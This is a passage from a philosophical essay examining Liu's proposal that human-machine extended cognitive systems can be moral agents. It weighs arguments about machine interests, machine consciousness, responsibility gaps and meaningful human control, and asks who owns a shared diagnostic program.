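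Liu concludes that reliable moral agents "should be human-machine integrated extended cognitive systems". On this proposal, the person and the machine together make up the moral agent, which can act on moral reasons and answer for what it does. In *Human-Machine Coupling*, Wang Yuzhou and Liao Xinyuan propose something similar for medicine, where doctors have trouble trusting diagnostic systems whose algorithms they cannot inspect.

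Brain–computer interfaces join people and artificial intelligence more closely. *Brain-Machine Intelligence and the Problem of Consciousness* covers systems in which artificial intelligence decodes a person's brain signals to move a bionic limb or produce speech, and can also stimulate the brain. Users still do not fully feel that they are the ones acting. This matters for Liu's proposal because people may reasonably hesitate to take responsibility for a movement that does not feel like their own.

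Liu also requires the combined agent to be one "both upholding human values and considering machine interests". The requirement to uphold human values is familiar, although people disagree about which ones, but the requirement to consider machine interests is unusual. In the ordinary moral sense, something has interests if its life can go well or badly for it. If Liu means this, then machines are moral patients, beings whose welfare counts for its own sake, and a person might sometimes have to give something up for a machine. The verbs "upholding" and "considering" suggest that human values would normally come first, since one can consider an interest and still decide against it.

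Zhai Zhenming (2026), in *Why Artificial Intelligence Lacks Consciousness*, would reject the second requirement. Zhai argues that consciousness depends on subjective experience and a biological basis, that artificial intelligence has neither, and that we should regard it as a "tool extension" of human abilities. As a tool, it would have no welfare. The matter is less settled than Zhai suggests. Wei Yidong (2024), in *Artificial Consciousness*, agrees that the general consensus denies consciousness to machines, but thinks the central difficulty is how we could tell whether a machine was conscious. Wei also describes a dispute about whether an artificial agent's moral status depends on its own properties or on its relations with others. On a relational view, a machine might deserve consideration without being conscious. Xia Yonghong moves in this direction in *The Paradigm of Ethical Governance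 of Artificial Intelligence*, proposing that instead of aligning machines with human values, we seek a "symbiosis" of values based on mutual benefit and mutual recognition.

The rest of Liu's proposal fits better with a more modest interpretation, in which considering a machine's interests means keeping it in working order as part of a combined agent. If Otto's notebook is part of his mind, anyone who tears out its pages harms Otto. Likewise, if a machine is part of a combined agent, neglecting or damaging it harms the agent. Zhai could accept this much. But then the interests belong to the person, or to the whole, and "machine interests" is a misleading name for them. Liu would need the stronger meaning to say anything new about what we owe to machines, and that requires an argument about consciousness or moral status that the theory of extended cognition does not provide.

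It is also unclear who is responsible for what the combined system does. If a diagnostic program misses a tumour and the doctor accepts its report, a court cannot punish the doctor and program as a unit, and the program cannot compensate anyone. Wang Liang and Liu Yufei, in *How is "Trust" Between Humans and Machines Possible?*, call this kind of situation a responsibility gap, because the machine is not a moral agent and responsibility is scattered among many people. They recommend "meaningful human control", which requires that the system's behaviour respond to human values and moral reasons, and that each outcome be traceable to responsible people. Luo Ao and Li Tao, in *The Possibility of Responsibility Ethics of Artificial Intelligence Based on Moral Regulation Mechanisms*, see artificial intelligence developing from a tool into a "quasi-subject", but they too want several human parties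 to share in governing it.

Liu could adopt both conditions. The combined system would then make the decision, while particular people remained accountable for it, roughly as members of a hospital committee can be accountable for the committee's decision. This reply is reasonable, but it weakens the claim that the system itself is a moral agent, because being accountable for one's acts is half of moral agency.

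The theory of extended cognition has a related difficulty about ownership. Zhao Wei (2026), in *元宇宙是心灵的延展吗?*, lists three tests for a supposed case of extended cognition: whether the process is cognitive, whether the outside part really helps to constitute it, and whose cognition it is. Otto passes the last test easily, since the notebook is his and he wrote the entries. A hospital program does not pass so easily, because thousands of doctors may use it at once and its developer can change it overnight without asking them. If each doctor forms a separate moral agent with the program, the developer can alter the judgement of thousands of agents with a single update. The developer would then have to share responsibility for the missed tumour, even though the combined system Liu describes consists only of a human and a machine.
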